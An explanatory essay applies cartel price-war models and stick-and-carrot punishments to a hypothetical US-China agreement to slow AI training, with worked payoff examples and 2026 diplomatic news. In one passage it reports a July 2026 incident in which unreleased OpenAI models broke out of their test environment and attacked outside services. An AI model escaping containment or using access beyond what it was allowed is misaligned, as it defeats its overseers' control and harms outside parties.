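# Temporary Punishment in AI Restraint Agreements: Price-War Models and Time-Limited Racing

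## What is a temporary punishment, and why consider one for AI?

A temporary punishment is a penalty that rivals impose on one another for a fixed time when they suspect that somebody has broken an agreement. They then return to cooperating. Economists developed the idea to explain cartels. The members of a cartel profit from high prices, but each could earn more by secretly selling extra, and none can take a cheat to court. Some cartels may survive anyway because a suspicious fall in the market price sets off a price war that ends after a set time.

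Two powers that wanted to slow artificial intelligence (AI) development would face much the same difficulty. Suppose the United States and China had a restraint agreement, a written or tacit agreement to develop AI more slowly than each could. Each government could see some of what the other did, such as building data centres, but not every training run inside them. No court could make either government keep its word, so the agreement would have to be self-enforcing. Each side would keep to it only as long as it expected cheating to leave it worse off.

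The counterpart of the price war would be a burst, a period of fixed length in which all parties punish suspected cheating by training AI without the agreed limits.

### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeated

Game theorists use the prisoner's dilemma to describe the temptation to cheat. In the table below, the United States and China each choose either to restrain their AI training or to race. Each cell lists the US payoff first and China's second. The numbers are illustrative, and only their ranking matters for the dilemma itself.

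| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If China restrains itself, the United States gets 2 by racing and 1 by restraining itself. If China races, the United States gets 0 by racing and −1 by restraining itself. The same holds for China, so racing is better for each country whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 0, although each would get 1 if both restrained themselves.

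The table assumes that each side prefers shared restraint to a shared race because very fast AI progress is dangerous. IFP, a Washington think tank, describes three risks if AI systems took over AI research: new means of attack could arrive before the defences do, humans could lose control of the systems, and power could become concentrated in the leading company. As an example of weak control, it cites a July 2026 incident in which unreleased OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and attacked outside services. IFP considers these risks plausible but hard to evaluate on present evidence, so a government could reasonably give a shared race, the bottom right cell, a better payoff than 0. If it preferred a shared race to shared restraint, there would be no dilemma, and a burst would not punish it.

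The game has no remedy if it is played only once. But rival governments meet repeatedly, and in a repeated game, where the parties play the same game period after period, each can base its next move on what the other did before. How much this helps depends on the discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that a party gives to the next period's payoff relative to this period's. With a discount factor of 0.9, a payoff of 1 is worth 0.9 today if it comes next period and 0.81 if it comes the period after. Impatience lowers the discount factor, as does doubt about whether there will be a next period.

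Cooperation also breaks down if both sides know which period is the last. Neither can be punished afterward for racing in that period, so both race. Because both will race then anyway, the threat of punishment can't deter racing in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period back to the first. Restraint in an AI race with a known end date would fail for this reason.

A threat deters only if the other side believes it. To rule out bluffs, game theorists look for subgame-perfect strategies, meaning that no party would want to be the only one to depart from them, whatever has happened so far, even during a punishment.

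### Grim trigger and the false alarm

The simplest threat that meets this requirement is grim trigger, which ends cooperation for ever at the first sign of cheating. The economist James Friedman analysed it in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971). Under the payoffs above, a party that cheats gains 1 in that period (2 instead of 1), then loses 1 in every later period because both sides now race and get 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, those losses are worth 9 today, nine times the gain. Grim trigger deters cheating in this game whenever the discount factor is at least one half. The threat is also credible, because a party that restrained alone while the other side raced for ever would get −1 instead of 0.

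All this assumes that each side sees exactly what the other does, but in practice the parties have to rely on a public signal, which they all observe and which is related to cheating but does not prove it. For a cartel, the signal is the market price, which falls when a member secretly sells more but also when customers happen to buy less. For AI, it might be the electricity that data centres draw or the performance of newly released models. A sudden jump in performance could come from a forbidden training run or from a better algorithm that broke no rule. The parties must fix a trigger, the value of the signal beyond which the punishment starts, and sooner or later there will be a false alarm, in which the signal crosses the trigger although nobody cheated.

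Under grim trigger, one false alarm ends cooperation for good. If the chance of a false alarm is 5% in each three-month period, two honest parties have a 36% chance of still cooperating after five years. They could set a higher threshold for punishment to reduce false alarms, but more real cheating would then go unpunished. The political scientist Robert Axelrod noted in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory* (2000) that grim trigger does poorly in computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma even when every player sees every move correctly, and worse when there are errors.

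The flaw would be especially damaging in an AI agreement, because a misread electricity bill would set off a permanent, unrestrained race, which the parties signed the agreement to avoid.

### A punishment of fixed length

The alternative is to stop the punishment after a set number of periods and return to restraint. Edward Green and Robert Porter built the best-known model of this kind, for cartels whose members see only the market price. The next table shows how much a cheater loses, in today's terms, when both sides race for a given number of periods after the cheating and then restrain again. The gain from cheating is 1 in every row.

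| Length of the punishment | Loss to the cheater at a discount factor of 0.9 | Lowest discount factor at which it deters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 0.90 | none below 1 |
| 2 periods | 1.71 | 0.62 |
| 3 periods | 2.44 | 0.54 |
| For ever (grim trigger) | 9.00 | 0.50 |

One period of racing is too short a punishment, since the cheater still comes out ahead by 0.1. Two periods are enough to deter a party with a discount factor of 0.9. Making the punishment longer than necessary matters because honest parties suffer the same punishment after a false alarm. Each of them loses 9 from a mistake under grim trigger, but only 1.71 under the two-period rule, which also leaves the agreement in place.

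These figures apply only if cheating always sets off the alarm. If it did so half the time, the expected loss from a two-period punishment would drop to about 0.86, and cheating would again be worthwhile. A three-period punishment would raise the expected loss to 1.22, enough to deter cheating. Poor monitoring therefore requires longer or harsher punishments, and it also produces false alarms.

A temporary punishment must be severe enough that the loss, multiplied by the chance that cheating triggers it, exceeds what the cheater gained. It must also be credible, meaning that the parties would carry it out when the time came. In the simple game, the punishment is automatically credible because racing is each side's best response to a rival that races. But real governments can meet after the alarm, agree that a burst of racing would hurt them both, and call it off. A cheater who expects this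 has little to fear, and governments have more reason to cancel a burst that would do more harm.

Each row of the table assumes that the parties return to their earlier payoffs after the punishment, which may not be true for AI. A cartel can raise its prices again after a price war, but a model trained during a burst stays trained, and its developers keep what they learned from building it.

### Calls to slow down, and what the United States and China have agreed

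Restraint agreements became a practical subject in 2026. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, signed a letter to the US government. They asked it to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask for a slowdown itself. According to IFP's summary, the signatories believe that the companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would bring serious risks, and that having the option to pace development is a good way to address them.

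Pacing roughly means keeping AI capabilities from advancing faster than safety work. IFP considers the term vague and proposes a narrower definition, in which experts would set thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated research. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move computing power and staff to safety work or to applications of existing AI. Progress could still be much faster than it is today. The definition matters for an enforceable agreement because a breach can't be punished unless the limit is defined.

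The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) appeared on 14 September in response to new commitments from the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and others. According to IFP, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, the former head of Google DeepMind, have all publicly suggested that they would support managing the pace of AI development.

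The two governments have moved much less. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, Donald Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). The summit did produce a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" (the Trump administration's term for AI) and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to the White House statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the new working groups could keep problems from escalating.

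On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides in the dialogue to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the plan contained no commitment to slow AI development.

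Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that both favoured at least minimal guardrails for AI but had not discussed what these would be (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The most definite result was an agreement, reported by Bessent, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how that will work in practice (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The leaders are due to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

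As of early December 2026, none of the announced agreements limits how fast either country may train AI, so there is nothing yet for a burst to enforce. Of what has been announced, the incident channel would be the most useful to a restraint agreement. The two governments set it up for incidents, not for checking compliance, but a government might use it to explain a suspicious signal before the other side reacted, which would prevent some false alarms. IFP proposes that Washington also use the dialogue to prepare verification measures with China.

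American policy also casts some doubt on the payoff table. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership, The Straits Times reported. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, his administration tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese entities rent in data centres abroad. After the meeting, Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne. A government in a prisoner's dilemma, which would have reason to fear a burst of racing, would talk and act this way while no agreement binds its rival. So would a government that prefers the race because it expects to win, and it would have no reason to fear a burst.

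Nobody appears to have proposed a time-limited burst of AI training as the penalty in a restraint agreement. Existing proposals rely on other penalties, and the closest formal models of AI racing use a permanent or irreversible race as the threat. The theory of temporary punishment is decades old and economists have tested it on cartels, but applying it to AI training is an inference that no published result directly supports.

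## How does a temporary price war deter cheating that nobody can see?

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, asked how a cartel could hold together when no member can see how much the others produce. The economist George Stigler had argued twenty years earlier that secret price cutting was the greatest obstacle to a cartel. Friedman's grim trigger seemed to solve this problem, but only for firms that can tell cheating from weak demand. In the theory, such firms never cheat and so never punish anyone, which made it hard to test on real prices. Green and Porter assumed that firms can't tell the two apart, and found that a cartel may need a price war from time to time even if no member cheats.

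### What the firms can see

In each period, every firm decides how much to produce, and all firms sell at the same market price. Each firm knows the price and its own output, but not its rivals' output. The price depends on the total output of all firms and on a demand shock, a random change in how much customers want to buy, which no firm can observe directly.

Without an agreement, the firms would be in Cournot competition, where each firm chooses the output that earns it the most, given what it expects the others to produce. Each firm ignores the losses it causes the others when its extra output lowers the price, so the firms together produce more than would be best for them as a group. The lecture notes *Collusion and cartels* (2019) describe the firms' position as a prisoner's dilemma.

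In a hypothetical market, two firms have no production costs, and the price in a month of ordinary demand is 12 minus their total output.

| | Output of each firm | Price | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrict output | 3 and 3 | 6 | 18 and 18 |
| The first firm cheats | 4.5 and 3 | 4.5 | 20.25 and 13.5 |
| Cournot competition | 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 and 16 |

Suppose the price is 4.5. The first firm may have cheated in an ordinary month, or both firms may have produced their 3 units in a month when weak demand cut the price from 6 to 4.5. The second firm sees the same price in both cases.

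A firm can't always assume that its rival has kept to the agreement. Glenn Ellison (2022), an economist at MIT, shows why in a simpler version of the model, where two firms sell to a customer who orders nothing in some months. A firm without an order does not know whether the customer stayed away or the rival secretly undercut it. If both firms kept their prices high after any number of months without orders, either could undercut the other every month and take the whole market without being punished. The firms therefore can't collude perfectly, however patient they are. Some signals have to lead to punishment, even if the firms sometimes punish each other when neither has cheated.

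### The trigger price and the war

In Green and Porter's model, firms agree in advance on a trigger price and a number T that sets the length of the price war. Each firm starts by producing its share of a restricted total and continues as long as the market price stays at or above the trigger. When the price falls below the trigger, all the firms switch to their Cournot outputs in the next period and stay there for T − 1 periods, whatever the price does in the meantime. They then return to the restricted output until the price next falls below the trigger. Green and Porter note that firms might arrive at such a rule without discussing it, but they assume an explicit agreement because the rule is complicated and requires close coordination. They also mention a variant in which the war lasts longer the further the price has fallen.

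To see whether a firm would keep to the rule, one has to know what the cartel is worth to it. Let π be its expected profit in a period of restricted output, π_C its profit in a period of Cournot competition, δ the discount factor, and F the chance that the price falls below the trigger. The value V of being in the cartel, counted from the start of a period of restricted output, is

V = π + δ(1 − F)V + F[(δ + δ² + … + δ^(T−1))π_C + δ^T V].

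The firm earns π now. With probability 1 − F there is no alarm, and next period it is in the same position again. With probability F it goes through T − 1 periods of Cournot profit before the cartel starts afresh. Solving for V gives

V = π_C/(1 − δ) + (π − π_C)/(1 − δ + (δ − δ^T)F).

The first term is what the firm would earn by competing forever. The second is the extra profit from collusion, which shrinks as price wars become longer or more likely.

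A firm that produces a little more than its share earns a little more profit, but it also pushes the price down and makes a war slightly more likely. For the agreed output to hold, the two effects must balance:

marginal gain in profit = marginal rise in F × (δ − δ^T)(V − π_C/(1 − δ)).

The last part of the right-hand side is the value a firm loses when a war breaks out. If the gain on the left were larger than the right-hand side, every firm would produce more than its share.

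Under this condition, a firm complies only because extra output raises the odds of a price war that would hurt it along with everyone else. Ellison points out that a firm that cheats a little will usually get away with it, because the price will probably stay above the trigger anyway. The other firms never learn who cheated, or whether anyone did, so the condition doesn't depend on detection.

### Why honest firms fight

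When the condition holds, no firm cheats. Each firm knows the others' costs and can work out that complying is their best choice, so it knows that a low price means demand was weak. Weak demand therefore sets off every price war, even though the firms know that nobody cheated.

The second result is that the firms fight even though they know this. Once a war has begun, Cournot output is each firm's best response to the others, as racing is in the simple game of the previous section. And if the firms had a policy of forgiving low prices, overproducing would no longer make a war more likely, so each firm would start to cheat. Ellison stresses that the scheme works only if the firms can commit not to call off a war together.

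Green and Porter illustrate the pattern with a hypothetical industry whose trade association publishes prices every week. The chance of a price below the trigger is 0.025 a week, and T is 11, so a war lasts ten weeks. Collusion then lasts 40 weeks on average before the price next falls below the trigger, which makes about one war a year. The firms spend a fifth of their time in price wars even though none of them has ever cheated. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for an American railway cartel of the 1880s.

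In Green and Porter's model, a sharp fall in prices followed by a sharp recovery is part of what keeps a cartel together. Such episodes had previously looked like a cartel breaking down and forming again, or like established firms driving out a newcomer. Some people therefore argued that governments need not step in, since competition was already at work. By Green and Porter's reasoning, a burst of AI training would not in itself show that a restraint agreement had failed, or that either side had broken it.

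### Why the best cartel accepts less than monopoly profit

The firms choose the restricted output, the trigger price and the length of the war. Levin (2006) notes in *Repeated Games II* that the last two involve a trade-off, because rarer or shorter wars waste less profit but leave more temptation to cheat.

Porter (1981), in *Optimal Cartel Trigger Price Strategies*, found that to earn the most over time, a cartel's members should generally produce more than the output that would maximise their joint profit in a single period. They give up some profit while they cooperate so that they need fewer or shorter price wars.

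The invented market above shows why this is worthwhile. Near the point of highest joint profit, a small increase in output barely reduces profit but greatly reduces the gain from cheating. If each firm produces 3.2 units instead of 3, its profit falls 0.4%, from 18 to 17.92, while the most it can gain by cheating falls 36%, from 2.25 to 1.44.

According to Porter, the best output stays the same or rises as the number of firms or the randomness of demand increases. With a very large number of firms, it reaches the Cournot level, which is what firms would produce without colluding.

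Nobody has shown that the result carries over to AI. If it does, two governments may do better to agree on a somewhat looser limit than the strictest one they would like. The looser limit would give up a little safety but could remove much of the reason to cheat, so the parties would need less punishment to enforce it.

### How long must a punishment last?

A simpler version of the model, with one form of cheating and one kind of alarm, can be solved exactly. Ozdaglar (2010), in *Game Theory with Engineering Applications*, analyses such a game with the same payoffs as the previous section's restraint and racing table. The example here has the same structure, but the reward for cheating is larger and each period lasts one month.

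Two parties have a restraint agreement. In a month when both comply, each gets c. A party that secretly trains beyond the limit gets an extra g in that month. At the end of the month both see a public signal. It sets off an alarm with probability α if both complied and with the higher probability β if one of them cheated. An alarm starts a punishment phase of T months, in which both race and get 0. (Green and Porter's wars last T − 1 periods. From here on, T is the number of months of punishment.)

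Let V be the value of the agreement to a party that complies. It gets c this month. With probability 1 − α there is no alarm and it is in the same position next month, which is worth δV today. With probability α it first has to sit through T months at 0, and the restored agreement is worth only δ^(T+1)V today. So

V = c + δ(1 − α)V + αδ^(T+1)V,

and therefore

V = c/(1 − δ + αδ(1 − δ^T)).

A party that cheats for one month gets c + g, but β takes the place of α in that month. A punishment costs it δ(1 − δ^T)V, the difference between having the agreement next month and having it T months later. Cheating raises the probability of that loss by β − α. It does not pay if

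g ≤ δ(β − α)(1 − δ^T)V.

We only need to check whether a party can gain by cheating for a single month, because in a repeated game of this kind, a party that can't gain by cheating once can't gain by cheating repeatedly.

Now let c = 1, g = 2, δ = 0.95, α = 0.05 and β = 0.5, all illustrative values. A cheater triples its payoff for the month and has a 50% chance of setting off the alarm, while honest parties face a false alarm every 20 months on average. The discount factor is low for a month, since a payoff a year away counts for only 54% as much as one today, but it would suit governments that doubt whether the agreement will last.

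With T = 6, V is 15.98 and the loss from a punishment is 4.02. Cheating raises the probability of punishment by 0.45, so the expected loss from cheating is 0.45 × 4.02 = 1.81, which is less than the gain of 2. With T = 7, V is 15.55, the loss from a punishment is 4.45, and the expected loss from cheating is 2.005, so seven months is the shortest punishment that deters cheating. Honest parties cooperate for 20 months on average and then race for 7, so they spend 7 months out of 27, or 26% of the time, in punishment even though nobody cheated.

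| Length of punishment | Value of the agreement (V) | Expected loss from cheating once | Share of months in punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 17.61 | 1.07 | 13% |
| 6 months | 15.98 | 1.81 | 23% |
| 7 months | 15.55 | 2.00 | 26% |
| 12 months | 13.92 | 2.74 | 38% |
| 24 months | 11.96 | 3.62 | 55% |
| For ever | 10.26 | 4.38 | 100% in the long run |

The agreement would be worth 20 without false alarms. Lengthening the punishment from 7 months to 12 reduces the agreement's value by a tenth without preventing any more cheating, because nobody cheats when the punishment lasts 7 months.

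The second-to-last column also shows that lengthening the punishment has diminishing returns. Months far in the future count for little, and each extension makes the agreement less valuable, so a party has less to lose by risking it. Even a permanent punishment can't deter a gain above 4.38.

With a 7-month punishment, the expected loss from cheating exceeds the gain by only 0.2%, so the punishment would not deter cheating if the gain were 2.1 instead of 2. Governments would not know the gain that precisely, so a 12-month punishment, which deters cheating for any gain up to 2.7, might be worth the extra five months.

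### Detection matters more than patience

Solving the condition for T gives the minimum length directly:

T ≥ ln(1 − g(1 − δ)/(δ[(β − α)c − αg]))/ln δ.

If the part in square brackets is zero or negative, or if the fraction reaches 1, no punishment is long enough to deter cheating. The next table shows how the minimum length changes with β, the chance that cheating sets off the alarm, with everything else fixed.

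| Chance that cheating sets off the alarm | Shortest sufficient punishment | Share of months in punishment |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 months | 13% |
| 80% | 4 months | 17% |
| 50% | 7 months | 26% |
| 40% | 11 months | 35% |
| 30% | 24 months | 55% |
| 26% | 62 months | 76% |
| 25% | none | – |

The cut-off is about 25.5%. At that point, even permanent punishment would not deter cheating, although cheating would still be five times as likely as honesty to set off the alarm. The agreement works poorly well before that, since at 30% the parties would have to race more than half the time to enforce it.

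Greater patience makes less difference. With β back at 50%, raising δ from 0.95 to 0.99 shortens the punishment only from 7 months to 6, and parties that did not discount the future at all would still need 6. Less patience can do more harm, since the minimum is 10 months when δ is 0.9, and below about 0.85 no punishment is long enough to deter cheating. A larger gain from cheating is worse still. If it were 4 instead of 2, the parties would need 36 months of punishment and would spend 64% of their time in it.

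Fewer false alarms help honest parties directly. If α fell from 5% to 2.5% and β stayed at 50%, the minimum punishment would be 6 months, and honest parties would spend 13% of the time in punishment instead of 26%.

Wolitzky (2024), in *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring*, derives a limit that explains why patience counts for so little. It applies to schemes in which both players always act alike, as they do in a price war. In the notation used here, the best average payoff per period is

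c − gα/(β − α),

provided that the players are patient enough to cooperate at all. The discount factor does not appear. More patient players can make do with less punishment, but they also mind it more when it comes, and the two effects cancel out. In the monthly example the limit is 0.78, compared with 1 for perfect cooperation. The seven-month rule comes within a thousandth of it, so no other rule of this type could do noticeably better with the same signal. Only a better signal would help.

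### Choosing the trigger as well as the length

So far α and β have been fixed, but the parties can change both by moving the trigger. This complicates the case for short punishments. According to a survey by the economist David Pearce, quoted in the 2005 blog post *The Green-Porter model and APS(1986)*, Porter found that a cartel free to choose its trigger price should often make the punishment permanent.

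To see how that happens in the monthly example, suppose that the signal varies around its honest average according to the normal distribution, or bell curve, and that cheating shifts it by 1.64 standard deviations. A trigger set 1.64 standard deviations from the honest average then gives the α of 5% and the β of 50% used above. The parties could instead wait for a more extreme signal.

| Distance of the trigger from the honest average | False alarms per month (α) | Alarms per month of cheating (β) | Shortest sufficient punishment | Value of the agreement (V) |
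|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 standard deviations | 5% | 50% | 7 months | 15.5 |
| 2.00 | 2.3% | 36% | 9 months | 17.2 |
| 2.50 | 0.6% | 20% | 18 months | 18.7 |
| 2.86 (the limit) | 0.2% | 11% | for ever | 19.2 |

An extreme signal is much better evidence of cheating. In the first row cheating makes an alarm 10 times as likely, and in the last row about 53 times. The parties can therefore use a very severe punishment, because a false alarm would trigger it only once in 40 years on average. Ellison reaches the opposite conclusion, that the best scheme has the shortest war that deters cheating, but in his model a firm either receives an order or does not, so there is no trigger to adjust.

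For a restraint agreement, the case for permanent punishment is weaker than the table suggests, because it assumes that signals follow a bell curve. If extreme signals were more common among honest parties than the curve implies, as extreme values are for many real quantities, waiting for an extreme signal before punishing would gain much less. The parties would also have to know that the monthly chance of a false alarm is 0.2% and not, say, 2%, and they could not learn that from a few years of data. If they were wrong, they would lose some months of cooperation under the seven-month rule, but the whole agreement under the permanent rule.

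Checking the signal more often can lower the parties' payoffs, because a week of data is weaker evidence about compliance than a month of data. Suppose that the monthly signal is the sum of four independent weekly ones, and that the parties react to each week separately. Even with the best trigger for weekly use, the average payoff falls from 0.96 in the last row of the table to 0.71. At the extreme, Sannikov and Skrzypacz show in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* that two firms selling identical goods can't collude at all if noisy information arrives continuously, without sudden events, and both can respond to it quickly. A restraint agreement might therefore do better to gather evidence for some months before deciding whether to punish, although a cheater could use that time to get further ahead.

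### When the signal points to the cheater

A price war punishes everybody because the firms can't tell from the market price who cheated. With better information, they could avoid much of the waste. Ellison describes later work by Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin, who showed that firms can often replace the war with a transfer. Suppose one firm sells mainly in the eastern United States and the other mainly in the west. If prices drop more in the east, the eastern firm is more likely to have cheated. The cartel can then shift some of that firm's market share to the western firm, which punishes the suspect with almost no loss to the group as a whole.

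In Wolitzky's version, each player has its own signal, and a player whose signal looks bad pays the other a fixed sum. If it refuses, cooperation ends for good. In the monthly example, the payment would have to be g/(β − α), or 4.44. An honest player would pay an average of 0.22 a month because of false alarms, but would receive the same amount from the other side. Under the price-war rule, that 0.22 is lost, which accounts for the whole difference between the payoff of 1 under perfect cooperation and the limit of 0.78.

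AI development would probably produce signals of this second kind. The electricity used by American and Chinese data centres can be measured separately, and a new model has a known developer. On the theory alone, two governments should prefer a penalty that falls on the suspect to a burst that harms both. But the suspect has to accept the penalty, and in Wolitzky's scheme it does so only because the alternative is worse. A burst could be that alternative, used only if a party refuses the penalty. Honest parties that always accepted the penalty would then never have to go through a burst.

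## Can a shorter, harsher punishment replace a long one?

Green and Porter's firms punish one another by going back to ordinary competition, so they can make a price war harsher only by making it longer. But if firms all produce more than their Cournot outputs, the price drops further and each earns less than it would with no cartel at all. Dilip Abreu's *Extremal Equilibria of Oligopolistic Supergames* (1986) shows that when identical firms all punish in the same way, the most severe credible punishment can be for every firm to flood the market for one period and then resume the cartel.

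This is the stick-and-carrot punishment. The stick is the flooded market, and the carrot is the return to collusion, which the firms get only if all of them took part in the flooding. If any firm holds back, they flood the market again in the next period. Unlike Green and Porter, Abreu assumed that every firm can see what the others produced, so there are no false alarms. He dropped that assumption in his work with David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti.

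### Why one punishment per player is enough

A penal code specifies what every player does after one of them departs from the agreement. Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, proved that a simple code, with a single punishment per player, can sustain any pattern of behaviour that a complicated one can. The punishment doesn't have to vary with the size of the breach, and resisting it doesn't require a separate penalty. An agreement between the United States and China would need only three plans, one for normal times and one for a breach by each government.

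Manea (2016) sets out the proof in *Repeated Games*. Under mild mathematical conditions, each player has a worst subgame-perfect punishment, which leaves it with the lowest payoff the others can credibly impose. Any agreement that holds under milder penalties still holds if each penalty is replaced with the worst one for the player concerned. A cheater would make the same immediate gain but face a worse future, so a player that did not want to cheat before still does not. The new threats are credible because each worst punishment is itself subgame-perfect.

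Abreu concludes that there is no need to "make the punishment fit the crime", but this depends on his assumption that everyone sees what everyone else does. A penalty far too severe for a small breach does the parties no harm if nobody commits the breach and nobody is punished by mistake.

By the same rule, if a player resists its own punishment, the others restart it from the beginning. This deters resistance if the worst part comes first, because a player partway through has better periods ahead and would lose them by starting over. A player that refuses to help punish another also commits a breach, and the others switch to the punishment meant for that player.

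The proof also assumes that the players move at the same time, so nobody can react to a breach until the next period. *When and How the Punishment Must Fit the Crime* (Mailath, Nocke and White, 2015) shows that a single punishment per player can fail when rivals can respond sooner. In one of its examples, an established firm can immediately fight a newcomer that enters the market on a small scale, but fighting is costly, so the firm does it only if it gets a better future in return. The two firms' later interests coincide, so the newcomer gets that better future too. The same future would be too lenient to deter a different kind of entry that the established firm can't fight, so what follows a breach has to depend on which breach it was. Two governments could run into the same problem, since a government that detected forbidden training might retaliate within days, and both would benefit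 from any restored agreement.

### A worked example

Suppose two firms sell the same product, and each unit sells for 1 − Q more than it costs to make, where Q is the firms' total output. Each firm's profit is then its own output times 1 − Q.

If the firms act as a monopoly, they produce 1/2 in total, or 1/4 each. The margin is 1/2 and each earns 1/8. In Cournot competition, each produces 1/3, the margin is 1/3 and each earns 1/9. A firm that cheats while its rival produces 1/4 does best by producing 3/8. The margin is then also 3/8, so the cheater earns 9/64. Its gain from cheating is 9/64 − 1/8 = 1/64.

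The first threat is permanent Cournot competition. A cheater then loses 1/8 − 1/9 = 1/72 in every later period, which has a present value of δ/(1 − δ) × 1/72. This loss offsets the gain of 1/64 from cheating only if δ/(1 − δ) is at least 9/8, so the discount factor δ must be at least 9/17, or about 0.53.

Suppose the firms each produce 5/12 for one period and then collude again. Total output in that period is 5/6, the margin is 1/6 and each firm earns 5/72. This punishment has to meet two conditions.

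No firm may gain by cheating on the cartel. A cheater gains 1/64 now and next period earns 5/72 instead of 1/8, a loss of 1/18. It complies if

1/64 ≤ δ × 1/18, so δ ≥ 18/64 = 9/32, or 0.28.

Firms must also have no incentive to deviate during the stick period. If the rival produces 5/12, a firm's most profitable output is 7/24, which earns it 49/576 instead of 5/72. The gain is 9/576, again 1/64. The firm then faces the stick again in the next period instead of the carrot, and so loses the same 1/18. The condition is therefore the same, δ ≥ 9/32.

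One period of flooding can be a heavier penalty than permanent Cournot competition because it costs a firm as much as four periods of Cournot play, all at once. For firms with a discount factor above 0.75, permanent Cournot competition is the heavier penalty, but either threat is enough to deter them.

The stick can also be too harsh. The next table shows the minimum discount factor needed to meet each condition for different outputs in the stick period.

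| Output of each firm in the stick period | Profit of each firm | Lowest δ that deters cheating on the cartel | Lowest δ that deters shirking the stick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (Cournot) | 0.111 | none below 1 | any |
| 3/8 | 0.094 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 5/12 | 0.069 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.50 |

At an output of 1/2, the firms earn nothing in the stick period. That would deter even very impatient cheaters, but the threat would not be credible from a firm with a discount factor below 0.5, because it would rather hold back and face the stick again than take part in the punishment.

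The two conditions also determine how much a less patient cartel can achieve. According to passages from the 1986 article quoted in the blog post *A note on Abreu (1986)* (2005), the carrot is the most collusive output that the stick can enforce, so the firms have to solve for both together. In the example, with a discount factor of 0.2, the best outputs are about 0.27 for the carrot and 0.39 for the stick. The firms then earn 92% of the extra profit that full collusion would bring, compared with at most 60% under the threat of permanent Cournot competition.

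A much harsher stick can work even better if a firm gains nothing by refusing to carry it out. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application*, a set of lecture notes on cartels, covers the case in which production costs nothing and the price can't fall below zero. If each of the two firms produces 1, their total output is twice what customers would take for free. Neither firm could raise the price by cutting its own output, so neither has a reason to avoid the punishment, and the cartel holds with a discount factor of only 1/8. If production has a small cost, firms can lose money during the punishment, and the minimum discount factor falls to 1/9. No punishment can lower it further, because a firm can always shut down and earn nothing.

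### When the punishment can't be harsh enough

Abreu's model sets no limit on the losses firms can inflict on one another. The price stays above zero however much they produce, and each unit costs something to make, so flooding the market can cost them any amount. Real firms run out of production capacity or money, or the law may forbid very low prices. In *Optimal Collusion with Limited Severity Constraint*, Billette de Villemeur, Flochel and Versaevel (2009) asked whether firms that can't punish harshly enough in one period can make up for it by punishing longer.

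They found that adding periods to the punishment lets less patient firms collude only if there is a limit on how harsh the punishment can be. Even with the best length, which is finite, the firms generally have to be more patient than they would without the limit.

The duopoly gives an idea of why. Suppose neither firm can produce more than 3/8. One period at that output supports full collusion for discount factors of 0.50 and above, and two periods lower the threshold to 0.37, still well above 0.28. A third period raises it back to 0.50. A longer punishment delays the return to collusion, which weakens the incentive to carry the punishment out. At the start of a three-period war, a firm that shirks merely adds one more bad period at the end, three periods away, and an impatient firm hardly cares about that.

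Billette de Villemeur and colleagues connect their result to the Quebec government's price floor for petrol. A 2006 study they cite, by Gagné and colleagues, found that price wars became milder but lasted longer under the floor, with almost no net effect on average margins. This is what one would expect if petrol stations were using longer price wars to make up for milder ones. Billette de Villemeur and colleagues offer their model as a theoretical explanation of the finding and did not test it on the data.

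### Best and worst continuations when output is hidden

In *Optimal Cartel Equilibria with Imperfect Monitoring* (1986), Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti studied Green and Porter's setting, where firms see only a noisy price. They looked for the best rule among all those in which the firms behave alike, rather than assuming a price war of fixed length. In 1990 they extended the method to other games with noisy public signals.

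They worked with payoffs instead of strategies. A player's payoff combines what it gets today with what it can expect from tomorrow on. The second part, called the continuation, depends on today's signal. As Levin explains, the continuation resembles the rewards and penalties in an employment contract, except that no court enforces it. It must therefore be the payoff from strategies the players would be willing to follow. Once the players know the best and worst payoffs such strategies can give them, they know the largest reward and the heaviest penalty they can attach to any signal.

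The main result is that after each period the players need only start either the best continuation or the worst. Manea calls this the bang-bang property, and it holds when the signal can vary continuously, as a price can. Pearce's survey, quoted in *The Green-Porter model and APS(1986)*, explains that a milder punishment has to be used more often, on weaker evidence of cheating, so the players lose more to false alarms.

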